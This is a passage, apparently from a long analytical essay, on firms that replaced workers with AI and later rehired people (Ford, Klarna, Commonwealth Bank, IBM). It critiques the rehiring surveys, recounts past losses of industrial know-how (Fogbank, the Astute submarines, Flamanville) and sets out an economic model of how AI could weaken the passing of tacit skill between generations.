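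It is also unclear whether anyone lost their job because of AI. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that some of the most experienced engineers left before the company could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford "let go of" them, but they may have retired or taken better jobs.

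Poon said Ford had wrongly assumed that it could feed its design requirements into AI tools and get a high-quality product. Design requirements are codified knowledge. They might specify how tightly a hose must fit, but an engineer who has worked on several generations of a car also remembers which hoses came loose. Poon said the most experienced people needed to train the tools.

Ford's veterans, who have no daily production duties, run mandatory weekly design reviews. Before the drawings reach a factory, they look for ways a part could fail. They also train younger engineers and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools. Using veterans partly to improve the automation fits the weak form of the argument about know-how better than the strong one.

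Ford still credits AI with part of its quality gains. One system uses smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator when something looks wrong. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that the system runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. A loose connection is visible in a photograph, but a weakness in a new design may not show until thousands of people have driven the car.

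Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of problems in the first three months of ownership, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. But Ford had also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams into one organisation, brought suppliers into design work earlier, and overhauled its software testing. It had replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in these areas, so getting rid of some long-serving people may have helped too. The largest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford attributes to better software. New-vehicle quality also improved across the industry (JD Power, 2026).

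Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America when it announced these results. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, called recalls a lagging indicator and expected them to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones. That is reasonable, since many recalls involve cars designed years ago, but it also means that the main test of the veterans' work will be recalls in the coming years.

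Ford's own executives said the company needed know-how that its AI tools lacked, which makes it the best-documented case of this problem. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a firm dismisses people and gives their jobs to AI.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, used an AI chatbot to do the work of customer-service staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in using it to cut costs, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. A spokesperson later told Hong (2026, *‘AI rebounding’*) that people were needed "for complex, sensitive cases". Klarna had directly hired a "small number" of highly skilled people, partly to find out where human agents helped customers most.

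Klarna went back to hiring some human agents but did not return to its old size. In November 2025, about six months after the interview, it reported that its revenue had grown 108 per cent in three years while its operating costs had risen only 2 per cent. Revenue per employee had tripled, according to Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025). Since total revenue had only about doubled, that would mean the workforce had shrunk by about 30 per cent.

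Klarna has kept growing since. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the net loss was smaller, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). These figures cover the whole company, so a good deal of bad service could go unnoticed in them. If a customer with a disputed refund got a poor answer and never used Klarna again, nobody would see that in a quarter when many new customers joined.

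Klarna's explanation suggests the problem was more that its AI handled difficult cases badly than that the company had lost knowledge unique to its former staff. Klarna said it wanted skilled people, but did not say it needed its former staff. An experienced agent from another payments company might have done just as well.

### Opposite results in routine work

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But Illingworth reports that the bank was offering staff overtime and team leaders were answering calls. The bank later restored the jobs and admitted that its assessment was wrong. It had misjudged how much work remained, and would have needed more people on the phones even if everything its staff knew had been in a manual.

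IBM has had more success with AskHR, an AI agent that answers employees' questions on topics such as company policy. AskHR handles 94 per cent of these questions without passing them to a person, and there is no sign that IBM has undone the automation. Some people cite IBM's February 2026 announcement that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States as another reversal, but hiring beginners across the company does not return AskHR's work to people.

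Questions about company policy suit AI because the policy is usually written down and thousands of employees ask the same things. The 94 per cent figure comes from IBM itself, and an AI agent can answer a question wrongly without passing it on. Illingworth argues that the other 6 per cent includes requests where following the rule would be wrong. If so, a firm that kept too few experienced people to handle those requests could do serious damage while still reporting a high success rate.

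Such cases cannot show how often AI-related cuts succeed. A cut that causes no problems is less newsworthy. Lucy Beaumont of the testing company SHL told Bussewitz that a firm whose cut fails may also keep quiet, especially if its shareholders liked the original announcement. Nobody knows whether more successes or failures go unreported.

### What the rehiring surveys measured

Surveys could in principle include the firms that keep quiet. The three most widely quoted ones asked different people about different things.

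SHL commissioned an online survey of 2,036 employed adults in June and July 2026, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. Among the Americans, 19.1 per cent said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them back. The British figure was 13 per cent, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Both figures are shares of all respondents in each country, but the headline of Hong's article presents the American figure as a share of workers whom AI had replaced.

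Citing a survey of hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, Hong reports that 32 per cent of US managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. Illingworth gives the same percentage as a share of all US hiring managers. If 40 per cent of organisations had cut jobs because of AI, Hong's version would mean that only about 13 per cent of all organisations had reversed a cut, compared with 32 per cent in Illingworth's.

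Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources professionals. Barrientos reports in *The AI Boomerang* that two-thirds of the companies that had laid people off for AI were rehiring some of them.

| Survey | Who answered | What the percentage means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults, US and UK | Share of all respondents who said AI had replaced them and the same employer had asked them back | 19% in the US, 13% in the UK |
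| Robert Half | US hiring managers | Share of those at organisations with AI-related cuts who reported reinstating the same or similar roles (Hong's reading) | 32% |
| Careerminds | 600 human-resources professionals | Share of companies with AI-related layoffs that were rehiring some of the same people | About 67% |

The differences in wording could explain much of the gap between the last two rows. A company that laid off 100 people and rehired five would still count in the Careerminds figure. If every company in the two-thirds rehired at that rate, only about 3 per cent of all laid-off workers would have returned. Robert Half counted roles instead, so a company could appear in its figure without rehiring anyone it had dismissed. SHL counted people who had been asked back, whether or not they returned.

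All three sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. SHL sells employers tests for assessing staff, Robert Half earns money when employers hire, and Careerminds sells services to employers that are cutting staff. This is a reason to want independent figures, though it does not make the sponsors' figures wrong.

Robert Half also asked managers why they had reinstated roles. In the United States, 40 per cent of those who had done so said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace. Nearly as many cited relationship management (39 per cent), growth in demand (39 per cent) and the need for more human oversight (38 per cent), so the survey does not single out know-how as the main reason.

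The Canadian results are just as even. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* lists eight reasons, each chosen by 33 to 38 per cent of managers. Institutional knowledge comes fifth, at 36 per cent. The shares add up to 289 per cent, so managers gave nearly three reasons each on average. Most may have had several problems at once, or they may have ticked whatever sounded plausible. Either way, the answers do not identify a main cause.

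### Thirty million people asked back?

About 160 million people have jobs in the United States. If SHL's 19.1 per cent applied to all of them, about 30 million would have lost their jobs to AI and then heard from the same employer again. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, counted 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and another 121,401 from January to October 2026. The total is about 176,000, less than 1 per cent of 30 million.

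Challenger's count certainly understates how many people have lost work to AI, because it includes only announced cuts for which the employer gave AI as a reason. It misses small firms and dismissals that were not announced. But it would have to miss more than 99 per cent of cases to agree with SHL, even if every employer had asked every worker back.

The SHL figure is therefore not a credible estimate of how many Americans have lost a job to AI and been asked back. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties, or a layoff they only suspected was related to AI. People who answer online surveys may also work in jobs unusually exposed to AI, and some answer carelessly. The survey is more useful for what people say they would want before returning. The most common condition was a substantial pay rise, at 51 per cent, followed by guarantees of job security, at 42 per cent.

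SHL also cannot show what share of the people replaced by AI get asked back, because it surveyed only people with jobs and so missed anyone who had been replaced and was still out of work.

### Forecasts that people quote as findings

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecasts that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30 per cent of the employees they laid off because AI replaced them. One of its analysts, Tori Paulman, put the figure for large companies closer to 40 per cent. SmarterArticles reports that Gartner expects employers to rehire at a higher cost. Because these figures are forecasts, they should not be averaged with the survey measurements.

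*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester, another research firm, expects half of AI-attributed layoffs to be reversed, but with the work done offshore or at lower pay. This would restore much less know-how than rehiring the same people. If the manufacturer replaced the clerk with an AI agent, regretted it, and hired somebody abroad at half her salary, it still wouldn't get back what she knew about the pallets.

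Forrester also says that 55 per cent of employers regret laying people off because of AI. This figure may come from an April 2025 survey by Orgvue, a workforce-planning company, in which 39 per cent of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI and 55 per cent of those leaders admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. If so, people who quote both are counting one survey twice. Leaders who admitted to wrong decisions could also think that they dismissed the wrong people but were right to cut jobs.

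### Layoffs that AI did not cause

An employer that attributes a layoff to AI may already be using AI to do the work, may only expect AI to do it later, or may want the money to pay for AI. Bussewitz notes that the AI-related cuts announced in 2026 included jobs that companies eliminated to free up money for the technology. If such a company later hires again, it may be only because it found the money, which would not show whether AI could do the work.

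Nita Chhinzer, who teaches management at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter (*Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?*, 2026) that companies had cut jobs in the hope of savings that had not yet happened, which she thinks is new. She also blames outdated job descriptions, which list tasks but leave out work such as spotting problems and helping colleagues. A manager who relied on the clerk's job description would see invoice matching, which an agent can do, but no mention of the woman at the depot.

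Other employers use AI as an excuse for layoffs. In *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*, Colacurcio (2026) calls this "AI washing", a term she takes from a newspaper article by a former Lululemon executive. The excuse is attractive because it makes a firm sound modern, when blaming falling sales would make it sound in trouble.

Syndio, the company Colacurcio runs, is hard to classify. It was changing from a software consultancy into what she calls an AI-centric technology company. In May 2026 it eliminated several roles, including that of Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years. It also gave some of the remaining staff bigger jobs with sales quotas, assuming they would accept, but several resigned within a few months. In August Vidales applied for a newly opened role and Syndio rehired him.

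Colacurcio writes that companies sometimes do not understand the value of institutional knowledge until they lose it. Her account supports this, but it does not describe an AI system taking over Vidales's work and failing. The people she most regretted losing had resigned because their jobs changed. A hiring manager at such a company could still truthfully report in a survey that the company had cut a role because of AI and later brought back a similar one.

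### Records that could settle the matter

Payroll records would be much better evidence than recollections. They show whom a firm dismissed, whether it rehired the same person, how long that took, and at what pay. German social security records, which Jäger and colleagues used to study deaths, follow workers between employers and could be used to count these rehires. Researchers would have to include every firm that made cuts, so that they also counted unpublicized successes and failures.

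Rehiring after AI layoffs also needs to be compared with rehiring after ordinary layoffs, because firms took people back long before AI. Suppose firms rehire 60 of every 1,000 people they lay off for AI within two years. If they also rehire 50 of every 1,000 after other layoffs, AI accounts for at most ten of the 60. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports a recent rise in rehiring in staff records analysed by Visier, a workforce-data company. Visier's researcher said it was hard to tell what was causing the rise.

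Payroll records do not include the reason for a job cut. Researchers would have to ask each firm at the time of the cut which tasks AI was already doing, because the firm might change its account once it knew how the cut had turned out. They would also have to track job advertisements and contracts with outside suppliers, or they would miss work that came back under another title or in another country.

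Researchers could test whether firms rehired people for their local know-how by comparing returning employees with equally experienced people from elsewhere. Even a perfect count of rehires would not show the firms' reason for rehiring. Ford could make the comparison now, since its veteran engineers include both returning employees and people from suppliers. If design reviews led by the returning employees caught more faults, knowledge of how Ford builds cars would probably be the reason. If the two groups did equally well, Ford had mainly been short of experienced engineers, whom it could have hired from anywhere.

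## Can lost know-how be recovered, and at what cost?

If the accounts clerk gives three months' notice, her employer can still learn about the pallets from her before she leaves. If it doesn't, it may find out only after overpaying for a year. Keeping know-how looks much cheaper than recovering it in such cases, although a firm pays to keep know-how whether or not it needs it again, and it can relearn some of what it loses at a tolerable cost.

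### Before people leave

David DeLong's *Lost Knowledge* (2004), a book about ageing workforces, discusses many of the usual remedies. An experienced person can mentor younger colleagues or work alongside her successor. She can retire in phases, working fewer days each year. The firm can hold an exit interview in her last weeks. It can also support communities of practice, which are groups of people who do similar work and share what they have learned, as the copier technicians did over breakfast.

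Controlled tests of these practices are rare, and much of the support for them comes from case studies and common sense. The study of loan officers gives some indirect support to handovers, since the bank's losses were smaller when it knew about an absence in advance. The case for exit interviews is weaker, because the clerk would have about an hour to recall fifteen years of exceptions, with no invoice to remind her of them.

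The spacing of handover days may matter as much as their number. Suppose the manufacturer will pay for 52 days of the clerk's time after her successor starts. If she works full-time, they overlap for about ten weeks. They will close the monthly accounts two or three times, but they may not see a year-end or a strike at the depot. If she comes in one day a week, the same 52 days last a year. Her successor handles most problems alone and saves questions for the clerk's next visit. The successor should learn more about rare problems this way, provided the clerk wants to stay on and the successor can cope between visits.

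### Asking a colleague how she sells

A field experiment at a sales company provides the best evidence that conversation can pass know-how between people. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) tested three ways of getting sales agents to learn from each other. They paired some agents with a randomly chosen partner and encouraged them to discuss their sales techniques in short meetings. Other pairs got no meetings but could earn a bonus by raising their joint sales. A third group had both. An early draft, *Fostering Productive Interactions*, reports more than 650 agents, a $100 bonus and two control groups, one of them at a different site. According to a 2018 draft, the partners also talked over lunch.

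Agents in the meetings group increased their sales by more than 15 per cent on average, and Sandvik and colleagues report that the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. If the gain stayed at 15 per cent, the average agent made three extra weeks' worth of sales in those 20 weeks. Pairs who had only the bonus sold more during the experiment but not afterwards. Adding the bonus to the meetings made little difference.

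Comparison with the bonus-only pairs helps show that the agents who had meetings learned something. The bonus-only pairs improved only while the bonus lasted, as expected if they were just trying harder for the reward. The gains from the meetings continued, and they were largest for agents whose partner was a high performer. Friendship or friendly rivalry could explain some of this, but learning fits the whole pattern better.

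The results also suggest that the main obstacle was asking for help, not getting others to give it. A joint bonus pays a good seller to help a weaker one, but it added little once the two were already meeting. In a commentary on the experiment, Bounds (2020) lists obstacles such as the effort of setting up a meeting and not knowing whom to ask, both of which the meetings removed. Sandvik told Tulane University that managers may need to arrange such conversations, and that the conversations cost little.

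A firm should be careful about expecting the same result from its departing veterans. The experiment did not ask anyone to train a replacement, so the good sellers had less to fear than the clerk does. Bounds notes that the researchers warn against assuming the results apply outside sales. Sales agents also find out quickly whether a new technique works, whereas the clerk's successor could approve a false invoice and never hear about it. In a short meeting, people can pass on only what they can explain or demonstrate, so the agents probably exchanged more unwritten knowledge than strictly tacit knowledge.

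### The material that came out too pure

Fogbank is a material in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose are secret, but official accounts describe in unusual detail the trouble the government had in making it again. The government produced it in the 1980s, partly for the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. It ended production in the early 1990s and later dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot line. In 2000 it began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed Fogbank again.

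By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, had few records of how to make Fogbank, and nearly everyone who knew how had retired or left. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, NNSA knew that Fogbank was one of the programme's biggest risks and planned three precautions. It would open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years for practice, and experiment on the pilot line in the meantime. It would also develop a substitute material.

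None of these went to plan. The new plant opened about a year late. Money for the pilot line ran out in 2003, and the work that resumed in 2004 was less than NNSA had intended. NNSA dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had itself warned that such reasoning is often wrong.

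In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal that explained why. The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records, and its Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warhead needed the impurity. NNSA had to change the process to make the new material as impure as the old. Microsoft (2016), in a magazine for software developers, attributes the problems to modern cleaning processes.

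The original staff had apparently never recognised that the impurity mattered, because their process always supplied it. If so, nobody had ever known the missing fact, which means it was neither tacit nor unwritten knowledge, and an exit interview in 1990 would not have revealed it. The old staff could still have described how they cleaned the material, and somebody comparing their method with the new one might then have spotted the difference before 2007.

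The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to the substitute, which NNSA had revived. The other $24 million went to keeping a separate assembly plant on standby, including keeping its technicians in practice.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement that appears in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any complex new production line has such difficulties and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original, though it admitted that retirements had made this production line harder to set up. In a separate commentary, the Center argued that GAO had found bad management rather than a shortage of technical expertise.

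GAO's account partly supports both sides. NNSA needed two years of practice because know-how had been lost, but it got only one because of poor management. The plant opened a year late, and the warhead was also a year late.

Keeping the old plant and its staff ready might still have been more expensive than losing the know-how. If it had cost $5 million a year, an invented figure that may well be too low, the total from 1992 to 2007 would have been $75 million, more than the whole overrun. Fuller records would have been much cheaper. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that the staff of Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads, documented every process in detail, and that the laboratory still relies on those records. But even careful staff tend to record what they think is important, so the staff at the Fogbank plant might have left out the impurity.

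### When nobody practises any more

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had argued more generally in 1995, five years before NNSA decided to restart production, that people could in a sense "uninvent" a technology. They held that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as published physics. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge could die out, and anyone who wanted such weapons later would have to reinvent part of it.

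MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the first atomic bomb project. In MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, which reprints their article, they describe how confident the physicists were at first. One future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, saying the rest would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi explained in The Independent that some were doing work the plan had assigned elsewhere, but many were solving engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

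This shows that good theory was not enough the first time. A second attempt can still be slow and expensive, but it should be easier because people would know that it can be done and would have some records and surviving examples. Fogbank fits this more moderate view. NNSA had to rediscover part of the process, but it succeeded within a few years of opening the plant.

Some people would welcome the loss of know-how about nuclear weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

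### Britain buys help with its submarines

When Britain ordered its first three Astute-class nuclear submarines in March 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class. Employment at Barrow, the yard that builds the country's nuclear submarines, had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers had gone too, as had many parts suppliers. RAND, an American research organisation, studied the programme for Britain's Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011).

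One problem it describes arose from a change in the drawings. Barrow's craftsmen had always worked from drawings with little detail, relying on years of experience to know how to build what was shown. New design software produced drawings that also set out the steps. At first the extra detail caused confusion and delay, though it might have been expected to help a yard that had lost so many people. The workers had to learn to follow the new drawings, and the designers had to adapt them to the workers.

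By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late. In 2003 the ministry arranged, through the US government, for help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, which builds submarines for the US Navy. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the project. Around a dozen moved to Barrow, and the rest stayed in the United States and exchanged designs with the yard over a secure data link.

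The Americans set up the design software and produced many of the detailed drawings. They taught the yard to fit out hull sections upright instead of on their sides, and helped it draw up a single plan for the whole job. An Electric Boat employee eventually became project director at Barrow. RAND reports that the design then began to make progress. But the ministry also renegotiated the contract and supervised the work more closely at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the American help.

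By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, above the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. Lost skills explain only part of the overrun and delay. The ministry had given responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine. Both sides had assumed that the new software would save money, but at first it raised costs. The contract also paid the yard for installing pipes and cables, so the yard installed them before the design was complete and later had to rip some out.

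Some of these mistakes happened because the government had also lost know-how. The ministry had cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four and was losing the people who could judge a contractor's promises. People RAND interviewed thought somebody should have noticed that the agreed price was unrealistically low.

RAND argues that planners should estimate how a gap in submarine building will affect the next programme and include that in its price and timetable. It does not conclude that Britain should have kept building submarines just to avoid the gap. An accounts office could plan the same way on a small scale, by budgeting for a bad year after the clerk leaves.

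### Flamanville and the shortage of welders

France had built dozens of nuclear reactors when its state-controlled electricity company, EDF, poured the first concrete for a new one at Flamanville in December 2007. But it had started work on the most recent ones 16 to 24 years earlier. In 2006 EDF expected the new reactor to cost €3.3 billion and to be finished by 2012. By October 2019 its estimate had risen to €12.4 billion, and it did not expect to load fuel until the end of 2022.

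EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out why. In *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville*, Folz (2019) found a general loss of skill, partly because specialists had retired and partly because those who remained had not used their expertise. EDF was out of practice at running a very large project. Its design offices sometimes issued specifications that no supplier could meet. Inspectors focused too much on paperwork and too little on the manual work.

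Welding was the worst problem. In 2010 the company making the reactor vessel's lid found defects in 80 per cent of one set of welds, and the repairs lasted until 2015. Faulty welds on a crane's supports, which inspectors had passed, caused a delay of more than a year. Folz blamed both a lack of competence at some firms and a shortage of qualified welders. In a report, France's Assemblée nationale also traced the weld defects partly to lost industrial skills. The nuclear regulator blamed the project's difficulties mainly on lost experience of major projects (Dalton, 2019, *Significant Amount Of Work Remains Before Fuel Loading, Says Regulator*).

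Lost skills do not account for the whole overrun. Folz called the original estimates unrealistic at best. EDF had allowed 54 months from first concrete to full operation, although an experienced workforce had taken 142 months just to reach fuel loading at Chooz B1, the first reactor of the previous design. The 2019 forecast for Flamanville implied about 180 months, and EDF did not load the fuel until 2024. The overrun is therefore much smaller when measured against Chooz B1 than against EDF's own timetable. Safety rules for pressure equipment also changed during construction, and the new reactor was larger and more complicated than EDF had allowed for.

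Folz compared Flamanville with Taishan in China, where builders finished two reactors of the same design in 110 and 113 months. China had been building reactors steadily for about twenty years, so it had plenty of qualified welders. This supports the view that practice preserves skills, but Taishan had other advantages. Its builders started later and could learn from the European sites, its managers were on site from the beginning, and the second reactor could supply spare parts for the first. Both reactors still took twice as long as planned.

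Work on a reactor of the same design as Flamanville's had begun two years earlier at Olkiluoto in Finland. People there were relearning how to build reactors, but their lessons did not reach France in time to be of much use. The supplier, Areva, was building the Finnish reactor and also competed with EDF for contracts abroad, and Folz thought the two companies did not work together closely enough.

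### Four ways of getting it back

A firm that has lost know-how can rehire the people who had it, buy help from outside, work backwards from what its former staff left behind, or relearn the job by doing it. The table applies these options to the manufacturer after the clerk has left.

| Route | What the manufacturer gets back | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rehire the clerk | The pallet charges, her eye for false invoices and her contact at the depot | Anything that changed while she was away |
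| Hire an experienced clerk or consultant from elsewhere | General skill and perhaps a better procedure | The firm's own exceptions and contacts |
| Reverse-engineer her decisions from old invoices and payments | Rules she applied regularly | Her reasons, her phone calls and most rare cases |
| Let a beginner learn on the job | Up-to-date knowledge and, in time, a new eye for false invoices | Lessons from any mistake that nobody notices |

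Rehiring former staff restores the most know-how, but only while the right people are alive, willing and still in practice. Many old programs could not handle the change of date in 2000, and according to Microsoft, retired programmers came back beforehand to repair billions of lines of code that younger colleagues did not understand. Ford's returning engineers are a more recent example. Rehiring was hardly an option for Fogbank, because most of the original staff were no longer available. Rehiring also leaves the firm as dependent on the returning staff as before, unless they have time to teach.

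Outside help is useful for skills that are much the same everywhere. Electric Boat had the skills Barrow had lost for designing and building nuclear submarines, but it still had to work with Barrow's equipment and people. Britain was also lucky that an ally had these skills and agreed to share them. A carmaker that no longer knows how to design a gearbox can't usually borrow 100 engineers from a competitor, though it may be able to hire some of them.

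Relearning by doing is the only one of these routes that works when nobody still has the knowledge. It is also the slowest, and a single project gives people few chances to use what they have learned. A welder who masters a difficult joint at the end of one reactor needs another reactor to work on. Folz therefore wanted France to announce a stable, long-term programme of building and maintenance, so that suppliers would find it worth training people. When the finance minister released Folz's report, the government gave EDF a month to produce a plan to address problems such as skills shortages, according to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*.

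### Rebuilding a program from the finished product

AI has changed reverse engineering the most. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, work that used to take teams of volunteers years.

Source code is the text that programmers write. A program called a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine, normally discarding the programmers' comments and many of the names they chose. A game's players get only the instructions. To recover the source code, an AI agent writes a version of it, compiles it and compares the result with the original game. Wherever the two differ, it revises its version and tries again. TechSpot pointed out that the task suits AI agents because software can check each attempt automatically.

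A perfect match shows that the new code does what the old code did, but not why the programmers wrote it that way. Suppose the rebuilt code limits a character's running speed to 7 units per second. The designers may have thought 7 felt right, or found that characters passed through walls at 8. The instructions would be the same in either case. The agent can add a comment with its best guess, but the automatic check cannot test it because the compiler discards comments.

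Not knowing the reason does no harm as long as nobody changes anything. An exact copy of the game keeps the limit of 7 and works. Copying the old Fogbank process exactly would also have kept the impurity, but the new process was different, so NNSA needed to know about it. Firms usually want an old program's source code so that they can change it, which is when the missing reasons matter.

Physical products are also much harder to check than software. An agent can compile and compare thousands of versions of a program in the time it takes a plant to make one batch of material. AI might instead have helped NNSA by listing every difference between the surviving records and the new procedures, but this would have revealed a change in the cleaning only if the records described the old process. Flamanville needed more qualified welders, which AI could not have provided by reading documents.

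The clerk's work lies somewhere between a game and a warhead. An agent could infer rules from fourteen years of her invoices and payments, then test them on the fifteenth. It might find that the firm always pays one haulier about 5 per cent less than the haulier bills. The pallet charges or a discount from the haulier would explain this equally well, so the agent could choose the wrong explanation and still pass every test on past payments. The error would show only when the haulier corrected its billing, because the firm should then pay in full if the reason was pallets but keep deducting if it was a discount. An AI interviewer could find out the reason by asking the clerk one question, if she is still willing to talk to the firm.

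## Where will the next experienced workers come from?

The accounts clerk learned about the pallets by matching invoices. That routine work also made her worth employing when she knew very little. If an AI agent does the matching, the firm has less reason to hire a beginner, and any beginner it does hire has less chance to learn what the clerk knows. Even a firm that keeps all its veterans will have to replace them when they retire.

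### The apprenticeship bargain

An experienced person who trains a beginner has less time for her own work, and someone has to pay for the lost time. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms will not pay to teach general skills, because a rival can then hire the trained worker. The beginner stands to gain most but usually can't afford to pay. The economist Luis Rayo gave Kellogg Insight the example of a famous chef who might want five million dollars to close her restaurant and train one novice. The novice could offer to pay her later, but once she had trained him he would have little reason to keep his word.

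Junior workers do routine work for less than it is worth, and in return they learn from senior colleagues. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes law firms that bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. Before she can leave, those fees cover her salary and repay the firm for training her. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the fees, but its senior lawyers still have to spend time teaching her.

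### Who learns from whom

Which seniors juniors work for matters as well as how many junior jobs there are, because some seniors have much more to teach than others. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) builds an economic model of this. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Everyone can see which experts are more skilled, but the knowledge behind the skill is tacit, so a novice can get it only by working beside the expert. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

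An expert needs a fixed set of routine tasks done to produce anything. Machines do some of these tasks and novices do the rest. Each expert needs more than one novice, so there are too few novices for every expert, and the least skilled experts cannot profitably hire any. Good practice spreads from one generation to the next because the best experts each train several successors while the least skilled train none.

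Novices compete for the best experts by accepting lower pay, but in the model pay cannot fall below zero, because novices start with no money and cannot borrow against future earnings. A lender can neither check what tacit knowledge they have acquired nor repossess it. So once an expert's novices are working for nothing, nobody can offer her more for a place. Few juniors work unpaid, but Ide considers very long hours for the pay much the same thing, and mentions junior investment bankers who work 100 to 110 hours a week.

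Suppose there are six novices and six experts, with skill levels of 10, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2. A project needs one expert and three novices, and its output equals the expert's skill. AI then takes over one novice's work on each project and does it equally well. In the last column, AI also halves the time an expert spends supervising each project, so she can run two at once.

| | Before AI | AI replaces one novice per project | AI also halves supervision time |
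|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the novices | Experts 10 and 8 train three each | Experts 10, 8 and 6 train two each | Expert 10 trains four and expert 8 trains two |
| Novices with jobs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Output now | 18 | 24 | 28 |
| Average skill of the next generation | 9 | 8 | 9.3 |

In the middle column, the best experts no longer need two of the six novices. Those two go to work for a third expert, who could not hire anyone before, and this raises output by a third. All six novices still have jobs, but those two now learn from an expert with a skill of 6 instead of 10 or 8, so the next generation is less skilled on average than it would have been.

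The best expert may drop her third novice even when both would be better off if he could pay her to keep him. Suppose the software would earn her $20,000 more than he would, even if he worked for nothing. Learning from her instead of from the next-best mentor would leave him $100,000 better off over his career. He would be willing to pay her $30,000 for the place, but he has no savings, cannot borrow and has no wage left to give up. She buys the software, and together they are $80,000 worse off than if he had stayed. In Ide's model, such losses can make automation harmful overall if the income of later generations is given enough weight.

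### How long before the loss outweighs the gain?

In the example, the damage does not last. Nobody is better than 10, so that level of skill reaches everyone after two generations without AI and after three with it. Output is higher with AI the whole time. Ide gets a permanent slowdown because he assumes that skill has no upper limit and that exceptional experts are fairly common, so there is always better practice that has yet to spread. Output then grows from one generation to the next at a rate g, which in the long run is given by:

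1 + g = (N − I)^θ

N is the number of routine tasks in a project and I is the number that machines do, so N − I is the number of novices each expert trains. The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

For his graphs, Ide sets N at 2.7, I at 1 and θ at 0.5. Each expert then trains 1.7 novices on average, and output grows by 30 per cent a generation. If AI takes over another 0.5 of a task, each expert trains 1.2 novices and growth drops to 10 per cent. Output first rises by 68 per cent, partly because machines in these graphs are twice as productive as novices. Slower growth cancels that gain in three generations, and after four, output is 16 per cent lower than it would have been without the change. Ide's discounting treats a generation as ten years, so the gain disappears after about thirty years.

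These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The model assumes that automation improves once and then stays the same, but thirty years is long enough for AI to change a great deal. If AI kept improving, it could make up for the weaker mentors before anyone noticed that they were weaker. Ide also recognises that AI might store and apply tacit knowledge itself, or teach novices directly, as the customer-support assistant seems to have done to some extent. The model is more convincing as an account of how a loss could happen while junior employment holds steady than as a forecast that it will.

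### When AI lets the best experts train more people

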